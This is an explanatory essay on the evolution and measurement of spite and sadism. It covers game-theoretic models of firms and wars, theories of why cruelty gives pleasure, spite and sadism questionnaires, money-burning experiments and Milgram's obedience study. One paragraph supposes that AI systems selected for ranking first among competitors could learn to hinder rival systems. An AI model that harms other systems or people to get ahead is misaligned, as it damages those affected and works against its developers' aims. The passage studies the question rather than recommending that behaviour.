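If B doesn't know that A is spiteful, it makes 4 as usual. A makes 6 and earns 12, while B earns 8. A earns 4 less than a self-interested firm would, but if these are the only two firms, it is still ahead. In a large population of firms paired at random, almost everyone else earns 16, so A's type dies out.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, studied how preferences evolve when others cannot see them. They found that a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality is stable, where the moral part means doing what would be best if everyone did the same. The weight on morality depends on how much more often people meet their own kind than they would by chance. If they meet at random, that weight is zero and only self-interest remains. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to this result and a way to repair it, and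 argues that under broader assumptions any stable preference would lead people to behave like ordinary altruists. Neither version gives spite an advantage in a large population where people meet at random.

Visible preferences don't guarantee that spite survives either. In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that if evolution can produce any preference and players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. Roughly, this is because newcomers can treat each other well while treating everyone else as the existing players do. In the market example, two such newcomers would each produce 3 units and earn 18, more than the 13.5 that mutually spiteful managers each earn. Models in which spite wins often allow only a narrow set of preferences, such as different weights on spite, which rules out players who are generous only to others like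 themselves.

### Would a few powerful states become spiteful?

Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's condition to war. In their model, an even number of states form random pairs, and each pair faces a proposed division of a prize worth 1. A state can accept its share or fight, and a war is a Tullock contest.

Two self-interested states of equal strength would each spend 1/4 on a war and win half the time, so each expects to gain 1/4 and will accept any peaceful share of at least that much. Under Schaffer's condition, the smallest acceptable share is 1/4 × *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the total number of states. This is 1/3 with four states and 1/2 with two, so when there are only two, only an equal split avoids war. A state offered 49% would choose war even though it expects to gain nothing from it, because its rival would expect to gain nothing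 either.

Unequal strength changes which agreements work. If there are four states and one member of a pair is twice as strong as the other, a self-interested stronger state would accept any share above 44%, including an equal split. Under Schaffer's condition it needs about 52%, so it would fight rather than accept an equal split. In all these cases, war is wasteful and there is some division that both states could accept.

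The model shows how having only a few rivals could make peace harder to reach, but it assumes that selection has had time to shape how governments decide. Konrad and Morath suggest that governments copy others that did better materially, so decision rules can spread without any country disappearing. They offer their account as a supplement to other explanations of war, such as states not knowing each other's strength. Whether selection would favour spite among a few powerful states, firms or AI systems depends on several conditions.

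A competitor that hurts one rival also falls behind everyone who stays out of it. Suppose there are four firms in two separate markets like the one above. A firm that produces 6 while its rival produces 4 earns 12, but the other three firms average 13.3, so it is now behind. If it produces 5, it earns 15 and the others average 14.7. Adding two firms is therefore enough to make extreme spite a losing strategy, although a mildly spiteful firm still earns more than the average of the others. Similarly, a country that wins a ruinous war looks successful compared with its enemy but much less so compared with a neighbour that stayed at peace, so whether other governments imitate it depends a lot on which comparison they make.

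This protection is weaker when harm falls on all rivals at once. If every firm sells in the same market, overproduction hurts all of them. Firms that maximise relative payoff then drive the profit margin to zero, however many firms there are. But with many firms this destroys little profit, because ordinary competition has already brought the price close to cost. With eleven firms, total output is 11 at the Nash equilibrium and 12 under Schaffer's condition.

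Suppose each firm must earn 10 to stay in business. If A makes 6 units and B makes 4, A earns 12 and survives while B earns 8 and fails. A then has the market to itself and can earn 36. But if both make 6, both fail. The threat of elimination makes aggression both more rewarding and more dangerous. Even a purely self-interested firm might accept a temporary loss to get the 36. If falling behind doesn't threaten its survival, a competitor can ignore its rank and enjoy what it has.

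When rivals divide a fixed stock of land or customers, one side's gain is the other's loss, and harming a rival may be the easiest way to get more. Growth lets both gain, but rank still matters. If two equally rich powers grow by 5% and 3% a year, after a century the slower one is about 19 times as rich as it was, but the faster one is about seven times as rich as the slower. The slower power can accept this gap if its property is secure. If the leader can use its advantage to seize everything, the slower power has a reason to hinder the leader's growth, even if this also slows its own.

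Self-interested firms that meet repeatedly can keep a cartel going because each risks losing future profits if it cheats. This doesn't work for two rivals who care only about their relative payoff. Neither is ahead whether both earn 18 in the cartel or both earn zero without it, so the threat of ending the cartel doesn't deter either of them. Rivals who also care about their own payoff still have something to lose. Repeated play also gives a spiteful competitor time to build a reputation that makes others give way.

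A single struggle among existing powers can reward a spiteful power without making spite more common. Spite spreads through selection only if successful competitors multiply or others copy them, and the trait that made them successful carries over. States and large firms rarely reproduce, and there are few of them to learn from. Imitators may also copy the wrong trait, such as a rich country's tax system when its willingness to fight was what made it successful.

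AI systems could meet this last condition more easily than states do, since developers can copy a successful system exactly and discard the others. This copying can favour spite if developers keep the system that ranks first among a few acting in the same environment, because hindering the others can help it survive. Competitive training might create this kind of pressure. A system gains nothing by making others do worse if developers instead keep whichever one does its own task best. Even a system selected for ranking first might harm its rivals only as a means to that end, and have no preference for their loss once the ranking stops.

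## Why hurting others can feel good

Some people enjoy hurting others, though harmful behaviour can also spread without anyone enjoying it, as when firms overproduce because they copy whichever competitor is ahead. Researchers disagree about where the pleasure comes from. They have traced it to hunting, struggles over rank and revenge, and psychologists who interview former fighters argue that violence can also be rewarding by itself. These explanations can overlap, but they differ on when hurting others should feel best.

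| Source of the pleasure | When harm should feel best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | When the victim struggles, cries out and bleeds | Signs of pain put most people off |
| Rank | When a serious rival submits, especially in public | People enjoy hurting the powerless just as much, even in private |
| Revenge | When the victim has wronged the avenger or his family | People enjoy hurting the innocent |
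| Violence itself | When the attacker is used to fighting, whatever he gains by it | The enjoyment vanishes once there is no loot or status to win |

### Hunting

*Cruelty's rewards* (Nell, 2006) argues that cruelty is a by-product of predation. Hunting is exhausting and usually fails. In one set of observations on Isle Royale, wolves killed a moose in only 6 of 131 hunts, and individual Hadza hunters in Tanzania fail on 97% of days. Nell reasons that something must reward hunters before they eat, and that the prey's struggles, cries and blood became rewarding because they regularly came just before food. Nell thinks that about 1.5 million years ago, early humans who understood that victims suffer found uses for inflicting pain, such as punishing people and frightening rivals, and that the old rewards of the hunt made cruelty enjoyable.

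Some of Nell's evidence comes from electrical stimulation of animals' brains. Animals will stimulate themselves at sites where the current produces the quiet, stalking attack of a hunter, but most soon learn to turn it off at sites where it produces rage. Hunting therefore seems to feel better than anger, but this doesn't show that the predator likes the prey's pain. In a commentary published with the article, Ralf-Peter Behrendt points out that the prey's terror could make a predator try harder even if the terror isn't what the predator enjoys.

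Another commentator, Schuster, notes that in the laboratory a signal for food soon loses its appeal once the food stops coming. Few people today kill what they eat, so the link between pain and food should have faded. Katy Tapper suggests that people can learn to enjoy others' pain through other rewards. A boy who hits another child, making him cry and hand over his toys, may come to enjoy the crying itself. This could also explain cruelty without bloodshed, such as spreading rumours. A theory about male hunters does not easily explain such cruelty, which Tapper says is more typical of girls and women.

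The psychologist Albert Bandura objects that in experiments that varied how much a victim suffered, signs of pain typically made people less aggressive. He also cites a study in which depictions of a rape victim's suffering aroused rapists but not other men. And people do more harm when they cannot see or hear their victims, although distance should make harming others less enjoyable if their pain were the reward. Nell replies that a missile designer once showed him, with obvious pleasure, a video of a rocket blowing up a drone. Since nothing in the video suffered, this is poor evidence that pain is rewarding. Nell conceded to his critics that cruelty probably has several evolutionary origins, including fights within a species.

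### Rank

Behrendt thinks attackers feel elated mainly because hurting someone makes them feel dominant. Fights within a species often settle rank and usually end without a death, and high rank helps males find mates. He adds that people enjoy scandals that bring down the powerful, even though these involve no bloodshed.

Nell agrees that cruelty can win status. He cites Boyle, a Glasgow gang member who slashed a boy in the first gang fight in his area to involve a knife, and whose gang idolized him within days. The disagreement is about what the attacker enjoys. A rival who grovels unhurt should satisfy an attacker who enjoys dominance, but not one who enjoys his victim's pain.

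George Ainslie proposes that cruelty can be a defence against our own sympathy. Sympathy is hard to control, and it can be dangerous to feel it for someone who might exploit or tempt us, such as a lover who has rejected us. Being cruel to that person is a quick way to suppress the feeling. On this account, people would be cruel to those they are tempted to pity, even those who don't threaten their rank. Ainslie also separates cruelty from the thrill of hunting or battle, where many people enjoy the contest but dislike seeing the victim die.

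### Revenge

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), argue that revenge evolved as a deterrent. They treat the pleasure of revenge as part of what needs explaining. Suppose an aggressor gains 2 by harming someone, then loses more than 2 when the victim takes revenge. If he expects the same next time, he will leave the victim alone. Pleasure could motivate the victim to accept the immediate loss from taking revenge in order to get this later benefit.

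McCullough and colleagues describe the effect using a "welfare tradeoff ratio", which measures how much one person values another's welfare compared with his own. Someone with a ratio of one half would make the other person lose up to 2 in order to gain 1 himself. The ratio can be negative, which amounts to a positive spite weight. McCullough and colleagues also distinguish between the regard a person shows when the other could find out and retaliate, and the regard he has even when the other couldn't. Revenge makes the aggressor more careful by raising the first kind of regard, but it doesn't raise the second.

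There is good evidence that the threat of revenge deters people from harming others. In a 1977 experiment cited by McCullough and colleagues, a stranger harshly criticised men's essays. A day later, the men could give him what they thought were electric shocks, and those who expected to swap places with him afterwards gave weaker shocks. Revenge also seems to be nearly universal. In a survey of 186 societies, 90% either practised or had formally outlawed feuding or personal retaliation for harm to a relative.

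If revenge protects a reputation, it should be more common in front of an audience. One study found that the presence of a third person doubled the chance that an argument between two men on the street would turn violent, though not every study finds that people punish more when observed. People should also care more about wrongs done to themselves than about wrongs done to strangers. In one experiment, subjects could pay to punish people who contributed little to a shared fund, either in their own group or in another. About 90% punished nobody in the other group, and subjects spent roughly seven times as much on punishing members of their own. But the same experimenters found little difference between punishment within and across groups in a repeated game.

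People also take revenge when it cannot deter anyone from harming them again. In an experiment, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reshuffled groups after every round, so that punishers could not gain if the players they punished behaved better afterwards. Subjects still punished each other. McCullough and colleagues reply that revenge evolved when people usually met again, and that people now also take it where it has no use, as when drivers attack strangers they will never see again. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because revenge that deters nobody no longer counts against it. McCullough and colleagues admit that those who see such punishment as altruistic could use the same argument.

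Deterrence doesn't easily explain cruelty to the innocent. A man who burns a blameless neighbour's money may frighten others, but he also teaches them that behaving well won't protect them.

### Fighters who enjoy violence

Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and other psychologists have interviewed former combatants about "appetitive aggression", which Meyer-Parlapanis, Weierstall and colleagues (2016) describe in *Appetitive Aggression in Women* as positive feelings about committing violence. *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former Colombian fighters, specifies that neither self-defence nor rewards such as resources or status drive this aggression. In theory, this distinguishes it from revenge and the pursuit of rank.

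The researchers measure it with 15 questions, each scored from 0 to 4. *Combat high or traumatic stress* gives the answers of 95 people about one phase of their lives as fighters:

| What they reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Beating a strong opponent was more pleasurable than beating a weak one | 73.7% |
| Making the opponent really suffer was exciting | 48.4% |
| They felt powerful when they went to fight | 44.2% |
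| Seeing victims' blood made fighting more enjoyable | 29.5% |
| They harmed others just because they wanted to | 9.5% |

No single explanation fits all these answers. The preference for strong opponents suggests that many fighters enjoyed winning a hard contest, while the pleasure some took in blood is closer to Nell's theory. Only about one in ten said they had harmed people simply because they wanted to, which is the answer closest to cruelty for its own sake. But someone who enjoyed an enemy's suffering in battle might not describe himself that way.

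*Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, claims that most combatants have felt pleasure in hurting others and that this is a biological predisposition rather than a sign of illness. Interviews can support the first claim much better than the second. Not everyone exposed to violence comes to like it. In *Perpetuating the cycle of violence in South African low-income communities*, young men who lived under continuous threat had an average appetitive aggression score of 15.4 out of 60 and a median of 12.

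Experience of combat seems to matter more than sex. In Burundi, Meyer-Parlapanis and colleagues found no difference between male and female combatants, and both scored substantially higher than civilians of either sex. This fits poorly with Nell's view that cruelty is strongly male, although he allows that women can be cruel. The finding doesn't prove that fighting creates the pleasure, since people who already liked violence may have been more willing to fight. Kosloff, Greenberg and Solomon (2006), in *Considering the roles of affect and culture*, suggest instead that hostile aggression isn't rewarding in itself, but that people can enjoy it when their culture gives it meaning, for example as a heroic victory over evil.

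The questionnaire also blurs the definition's distinction between enjoying violence itself and enjoying what it brings. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* reports that the questionnaire's designers based some questions on instrumental aggression, which is violence used to get something, and others on the medical criteria for addiction. A fighter could therefore score high because he liked what violence got him. And many people are tormented by killing. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress* acknowledges earlier findings that trauma symptoms are especially prominent among veterans who have killed.

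### What brain scans show

Interviews depend on what people are willing to admit, so researchers have also looked for signs of pleasure in the brain. De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, scanned men who had trusted a partner with 10 units of money. The experimenters quadrupled the gift, which left the partner with 50 units, including 10 of his own. He could return half or keep everything. If he kept everything, the man who had trusted him could punish him. While the men decided, the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when the punishment would cost the partner money than when it was only symbolic. Men with more activity there when punishment was free also paid more to punish when it cost them money.

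Dan Stein, another of Nell's commentators, overstates this study when he cites it as evidence that ordinary people, not just the occasional patient, take pleasure in others' suffering. The men were punishing someone who had betrayed them, and the scan recorded their brain activity while they were deciding, before they could see any suffering. They may have looked forward to revenge, or to getting their way.

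Activity in a reward region also doesn't prove pleasure. Behrendt notes that dopamine, a chemical messenger in these circuits, drives animals to pursue things but is not the experience of reward, and that many important events trigger its release. Nell himself cites a study in which a painfully hot probe on the skin activated the brain's reward circuitry. Suppose a region is active in 80% of the tasks that people enjoy and 40% of those they don't. If a researcher thought there was a 30% chance that people enjoyed a task, seeing activity there should raise that estimate only to 46%.

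### Boredom

Some harm may have more to do with a lack of anything else to do. In *On the relation of boredom and sadistic aggression*, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2021) showed people either a dull video or a more interesting one and gave them the chance to put maggots through a grinder, adapting an earlier bug-killing experiment. Of the 67 who saw the dull video, 12 put in at least one maggot, compared with 1 of the 62 others. (The grinder did not really harm the maggots.)

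Revenge and rank do not explain harming maggots well, because maggots have not wronged anyone and are not rivals. In further experiments, people could reduce another participant's pay. Boredom led only the more sadistic people to do this when they had several other options, but it also affected people who scored low on sadism when they had no alternative. The less sadistic people seem to have harmed others for lack of anything more interesting to do.

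### Whether cruelty satisfies or feeds the desire for it

Chester, DeWall and Enjaian (2019), in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, studied how people feel during and after hurting others. Across eight studies with 2,255 participants, more sadistic people were more aggressive, whether or not the victim had provoked them. They also reported more pleasure during the act, provided they thought the victim was suffering. This is better evidence of sadism than a brain scan, because it ties the pleasure to the victim's pain. But the more sadistic people were, the more their mood tended to worsen afterwards.

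A bad mood could make a sadist stop, if he feels guilty or disappointed, or it could make him look for another victim to cheer himself up. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see whether they become more or less cruel.

Some animal studies suggest that aggression relieves stress. Mary Dallman, another commentator on Nell, cites baboons that had lost a fight to a dominant male. Those that then attacked weaker animals had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than those that did not. Biting wooden sticks can also calm stressed rats, so the relief doesn't require harming another animal.

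Other evidence suggests that cruelty can escalate. Nell believes that a victim's fear and pain can make an attacker more savage. In *Combat high or traumatic stress*, 30.5% of the fighters said the violence had carried them away, and 23.2% reported getting used to cruelty. A person who gets used to cruelty might lose interest in it or need more of it to feel the same excitement.

How much a sadist will pay in a bargain depends on how cruelty affects him afterwards. The sadistic ruler described earlier got enjoyment worth 6 from tormenting a prisoner, so he would have paid up to 6 for that prisoner. If one prisoner satisfies him, he may pay nothing for a second. If tormenting the first increases his taste for cruelty by half, he will pay up to 9 for the second. A bad mood afterwards, worth −2 to him, would lower this to 7, but only if he thinks of it when he makes the deal.

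## How spitefulness and sadism are measured

Researchers need to measure spitefulness and sadism to predict when a spiteful person would turn down a good deal, or how much a sadist would pay to be cruel. Psychologists mostly ask people about themselves, while economists give people a chance to harm a stranger and count how many do. Few studies have used both methods on the same people.

### The Spitefulness Scale

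Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for spite because they knew of no existing one (*The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, 2014). They drafted 31 statements about harming someone in a way that also harms oneself, such as by incurring a fine or wasting a few minutes in a car park, and kept the 17 that best distinguished more spiteful people from less spiteful ones. One of the 17, which appears in Washington State University's *10 Scientific Facts About Spite*, is about being willing to take a punch if someone you dislike would get two.

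Every statement on the scale involves some disadvantage to the person answering, which distinguishes the scale from measures of aggression. If a punch hurts everyone equally, anyone who sincerely agrees that he would take one punch so that someone he dislikes would get two has a spite weight above 1/2 towards that person. But he may dislike that person because of a past wrong, so his answer may reflect a wish for revenge.

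Marcus and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 946 students and 297 adults recruited online. Its internal consistency, which measures how closely people's answers to different questions go together, was 0.94 in both groups, where 1 is the maximum. This is very high, but it shows only that the questions measure the same thing, not that the thing is spite. The scores were related to other traits as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

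| Trait | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Aggression | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Manipulating others | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Entitlement and exploitativeness | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Erratic, thrill-seeking lifestyle | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Proneness to guilt | −0.51 | −0.48 |

Men scored somewhat higher than women, and younger adults scored higher than older ones. The link between spitefulness and Machiavellianism surprised Marcus and colleagues, because Machiavellian people look after their own interests and spiteful acts also harm the person who commits them. They suggest that spiteful tactics may help such people reach long-term goals. If so, some people with high spitefulness scores want to harm others only as a means to something else.

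### Questionnaires for sadism

The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale has ten questions, including one about whether hurting people is exciting. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013), its internal consistency was 0.87 among the students who took it. A second study by Buckels and colleagues used another questionnaire, the Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies. Its seven questions about hurting people directly had an internal consistency of only 0.61. Five more questions cover "vicarious" sadism, such as liking realistic blood in video games. Scores on the two questionnaires have a correlation above 0.6, so they overlap a good deal but aren't interchangeable.

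Newer questionnaires are also short. The Assessment of Sadistic Personality, which Rachel Plouffe and colleagues published in 2017, has nine questions. The Short Dark Tetrad has 28, seven for each of its four traits. Some of its sadism questions are about violent entertainment, which many people enjoy without wanting to hurt anyone.

Researchers also use sadism scores to predict what people do outside the laboratory. *Everyday Sadism, Dark Triad, Personality and Disgust Sensitivity* cites a study in which sadism predicted the use of violent video games better than the other dark traits did. That result is partly circular if the sadism questionnaire included questions about violent games. The same paper cites a finding that people whose favourite online activity was "trolling" scored higher on sadism, but also on psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

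### One dark trait or several?

In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that the dark traits overlap so much because they share a common core, which they called D. People high in D put their own interests first, accept or even seek harm to others, and hold beliefs that justify doing so. The psychologists studied spitefulness and sadism, among other traits.

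The correlation of 0.71 between spitefulness and callousness fits this idea. The standard correction for measurement error in the two questionnaires raises it to about 0.8. But people filled in both questionnaires at the same time, so a habit of giving harsh or frank answers could inflate the figure.

D may be good at predicting who will treat others badly, but it is less useful for predicting how they will bargain, because a sadist could have the same score as a callous person who is easily paid to stop.

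Psychologists also disagree about whether sadism adds anything to psychopathy. Buckels and colleagues argue that it does, because a psychopath harms people when it is easy or useful, while a sadist will go to some trouble to harm them. They designed two experiments to test for this difference.

### Killing bugs and working to hurt a stranger

In the first experiment, 71 psychology students thought they were taking part in a study of tolerance for unpleasant jobs. They could kill bugs, help the experimenter kill bugs, clean dirty toilets or endure pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop each bug into the machine, force down the lid and grind it up. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

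About 27% of participants chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help kill them. These figures are weak evidence of how common sadism is, because Buckels and colleagues deliberately offered no pleasant alternative. Far fewer people put maggots through the grinder in the boredom experiment, where they could decline.

The more sadistic students were more likely to kill bugs after Buckels and colleagues adjusted for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. Each standard deviation of sadism roughly doubled the odds. But the estimate was very imprecise, and it was not statistically significant without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs. Among the more sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another task. Since the students picked their own task, this doesn't prove that the killing caused the pleasure.

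In the second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against a fictitious opponent. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other with white noise, at a level from 0 to 10 and for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose level 0, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some could deliver the blast immediately after winning. The others first had to count how often a particular letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text.

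When the blast took no work, psychopathy predicted its strength about as well as sadism did, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.57. When it took work, the number of times students did the counting correlated at 0.40 with sadism and 0.22 with psychopathy. Buckels and colleagues expected this pattern. If it holds up, it matters for bargaining because it suggests that sadists will give something up to cause harm that psychopaths would cause only if it were easy.

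The evidence is weak, however. After adjustment for the other dark traits, the effect of sadism in the work condition was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Judging by the degrees of freedom that Buckels and colleagues report, this analysis appears to have used only about 27 of the condition's 39 people. With 27 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be chance. The studies by Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, which had far more participants, give much stronger evidence that sadism predicts aggression in general.

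### Paying to burn money

Economists' experiments measure how much people will pay to harm others. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four at a Warwick University laboratory. The players sat behind screens and earned money in ten rounds of betting. Two players in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, had more to bet with and then received an extra gift. By the end, the favoured players had about £11 each and the others about £6.

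Each player could then give up some of his own money to destroy other players' money. The price varied between sessions, from 2p to 25p for each pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money by doing this, yet 62.5% of players did it, and on average players lost 48.7% of their earnings this way.

Such a choice puts a limit on a player's spite weight. At a price of 25p per pound destroyed, he can give up £1 to destroy £4. This changes his utility by −1 + 4*s*, so he does it if his spite weight *s* is above 0.25. If he refuses at that price but would give up £1 to destroy £10, his spite weight is between 0.1 and 0.25. In this experiment each player faced only one price, so each choice gives either a lower or an upper limit, but not both. Someone who burned money at 2p in the pound may have a spite weight barely above 0.02.

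The results don't fit the spite-weight formula well. The share of players who burned money was about the same at every price. Under the formula, this would mean that almost everyone had a spite weight either above 0.25 or below 0.02. It seems more likely that many players didn't weigh the price against the damage as the formula assumes. The price did affect how much they burned, since the average amount fell by almost half when the price reached 25p.

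The limits also depend on what the player expected others to do. If a player's balance fell below zero, Zizzo and Oswald reset it to zero and paid him £3 for taking part. A player who expected the others to burn all his money could therefore burn theirs at no cost, and his choice would show only that his spite weight was above zero. The rule probably didn't distort the results much, because players who burned money ended up below zero no more often than those who didn't.

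Confusion doesn't explain most of the burning either. Zizzo and Oswald removed ten people who seemed not to understand the rules, and the share who burned money hardly changed. They also gave some groups an extra spoken explanation, stressing that nobody could gain by eliminating others' money. Among those who understood the rules, this cut the share of burners from 67% to 58%, but the share of earnings destroyed rose from 46% to 58%.

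Envy and a sense of unfairness are more serious problems. Most players burned the richest of the others at least as much as the next richest. Players who received no gift also burned gift money much more readily than money won by betting, so they seem to have cared whether the others deserved it. Some of the favoured players burned others' money because they expected to lose their own. One wrote that he did it because he knew the others would "fry" him.

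Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, largely removed this last motive by carrying out only one randomly selected player's choices after everyone had decided, so nobody whose choice counted could lose money to the others. Almost 50% still burned money, but they destroyed only about 23% of the other players' earnings. Three-quarters of them still seemed to target richer players more, which suggests that many were trying to level incomes and not simply harm others.

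People who want to level incomes may be unusually cooperative. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) gave people random incomes and let them reduce one another's. Those who showed the strongest preference for equality were also more willing to punish free riders in a different game. If an experimenter counted everyone who burned other people's money as spiteful, the count would include some of these egalitarians.

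Envy also complicates the measurement of spitefulness by questionnaire. Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025), in *Spitefulness and envy*, found that people who scored high on spitefulness tended to be more envious, especially in a malicious way. They suggest this is partly because spiteful people have a self-centred view of fairness, caring a lot about being treated unfairly themselves but little about whether others are. Someone with this view might destroy a rival's money and sincerely describe the act as just.

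### Destroying money when nobody can tell

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) uses a "joy-of-destruction" game that removes most of these motives. Forty students at Tilburg University were paid to rate magazine advertisements, completing one to three questionnaires per round. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. Doing so neither cost nor earned them anything, and both partners could expect to earn the same amount. Because rating the advertisements took most of the time, the students had less reason to think that the experimenters wanted them to destroy money.

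In the open version, the partner could see exactly what had happened, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, each student also lost a random amount between zero and €1.60 in every round, so a partner usually couldn't tell how much of a loss was deliberate. Destruction rose to 39.4% of decisions. Mistakes should have been about equally common in both versions, so fear of retaliation better explains the difference. In both versions, destruction also jumped in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate.

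Students who had been given less work, and so expected to be poorer than their partners, did not destroy noticeably more money, and neither did students who had just suffered large losses. This makes envy and revenge less likely explanations, although Abbink and Sadrieh acknowledge that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. Boredom may also have contributed, since rating advertisements for eight or ten rounds was probably dull.

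Because destruction was free, a student's choice to destroy money shows only that their spite weight was above zero. Someone who would destroy 80 cents for free might not pay a cent to do it. But people's readiness to destroy money when chance could be blamed does not depend on destruction being free, since Abbink and Herrmann also found it in their later version, where players had to pay.

Pooling many such experiments helps with the small samples. Karakostas and colleagues analysed money-burning games with about 15,000 participants in total. Players made poorer by the experimenters destroyed money more often, and players treated outsiders worse than members of their own group. Both findings suggest that much of the destruction isn't general spite, which would be aimed at everyone. Karakostas and colleagues found no general sign that researchers were publishing only striking results. They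 also found that people look more destructive when experimenters use a common shortcut, asking players to decide in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

### Punishing people who cooperate

Another kind of experiment lets people harm those who have just helped them. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published a study of students in 16 cities, who played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and could put some into a fund that benefited the whole group. The students then saw what each member had contributed, and could pay one token to remove three from any other member. Students in every city punished free riders. In some cities, such as Athens and Muscat, they also often punished members who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was much less common in Boston and Melbourne.

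Paying one token to destroy three implies a spite weight above 1/3 if the player has no other motive, but other motives are hard to rule out. The students played ten rounds, so a free rider who had lost tokens to punishment might have hit back at the generous members, guessing that they were responsible. However, in a three-person game that Marcus and colleagues describe, players who had refused to cooperate often paid to punish others who had also refused, as well as those who had cooperated, so it is very unlikely that they were defending a norm of cooperation.

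### Faking and small stakes

People can easily see which answers on these questionnaires make them look bad. An applicant for a powerful job has a reason to deny that he enjoys hurting people, so we can learn little from anonymous students' scores about how well a questionnaire would screen leaders. Other people may claim to be crueller than they are, as a joke or to seem tough.

Experiments avoid some of this, because people have to act. But a laboratory can also make harm seem normal. Zizzo and Oswald used the neutral word "eliminate" and never told anyone to burn money, but they encouraged players to practise doing it on screen, some for at least ten minutes. Players who know the amounts are small may also treat the experiment as a game. Giving up 25p to destroy a stranger's pound is very different from giving up £25,000 to destroy £100,000, although the formula treats them alike.

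A questionnaire would be more convincing if it predicted who causes harm in experiments. Marcus and colleagues relied entirely on self-reports and left it to future research to test whether their scale predicts behaviour. Buckels and colleagues did compare questionnaires with behaviour, but even if we accept the correlation of 0.40, sadism scores explain only 16% of the variation in how often students worked to hurt their opponent. That may be enough to compare the averages of large groups, but not to tell whether a particular person would give something up to hurt someone.

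### How common is spite?

The share of people who seem spiteful depends heavily on what harming others costs and whether they can hide it:

| Experiment | Cost of destroying 1 | How often people caused harm | Spite weight if there is no other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of players | Above the price |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, open | Nothing | 8.5% of decisions | Above 0 |
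| Abbink and Sadrieh, hidden | Nothing | 39.4% of decisions | Above 0 |

Some of these figures are shares of people and others are shares of decisions. If 40% of decisions are destructive, 40% of people may be destroying money every time, or everyone may be doing it 40% of the time. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the distribution of spitefulness*, studied this with a bidding game in which players could raise the price that others paid. Most players behaved consistently over time and tended to cause either no harm or as much as they could. Marcus and colleagues put the consistently spiteful group at roughly 25%. This is evidence that spitefulness is a stable trait, at least within one game. But raising the price cost the players nothing and carried no risk, so the 25% may include people who would stop if they had to pay.

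Estimates also depend on how much ill will researchers require before they call someone spiteful. Marcus and colleagues report Levine's conclusion that 20% of players were spiteful, while Zizzo and Oswald calculate that under Levine's model as many as 86% might burn other players' money in their game. Both figures can be right because even slight ill will is enough to make someone pay 2p to destroy another player's pound.

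These experiments support the conclusion that a substantial minority of people, mainly students, will sometimes harm a stranger for little or no gain. They don't show how many would give up something important to do it, or how many would enjoy watching someone suffer badly.

Questionnaires are particularly poor at counting people with rare traits. Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 are extremely sadistic and all of them admit it. If 3% of the other 990 give the same answers carelessly or as a joke, the survey will count about 40 extreme sadists, three-quarters of them wrongly.

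## Whether cruelty comes from the person or the situation

Some psychologists hold the "situationist" view that orders, roles and group pressure explain most cruelty, and that enough pressure would make almost anyone take part. If ordinary people under pressure do about as much harm as sadists, as this view suggests, even a perfect test for sadism would predict little. Other psychologists put more weight on lasting traits, which are partly inherited.

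### Milgram's obedience experiments

The most famous evidence for the situationist view is *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), which reports an experiment at Yale University. Milgram recruited 40 men for what he called a study of memory and learning. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The teacher was told to give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time to a maximum of 450. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four scripted replies in order, from "Please continue" to telling him he had no choice. Teachers who still refused could stop and keep their $4.50 payment.

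Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict how many people would go to 450 volts, and their average guess was 1.2%. In fact 26 of the 40 men did, and nobody stopped before 300. Most of the men believed the last shocks were extremely painful. Many sweated, trembled or groaned, and 14 laughed nervously, though they insisted afterwards that they had not enjoyed hurting the learner.

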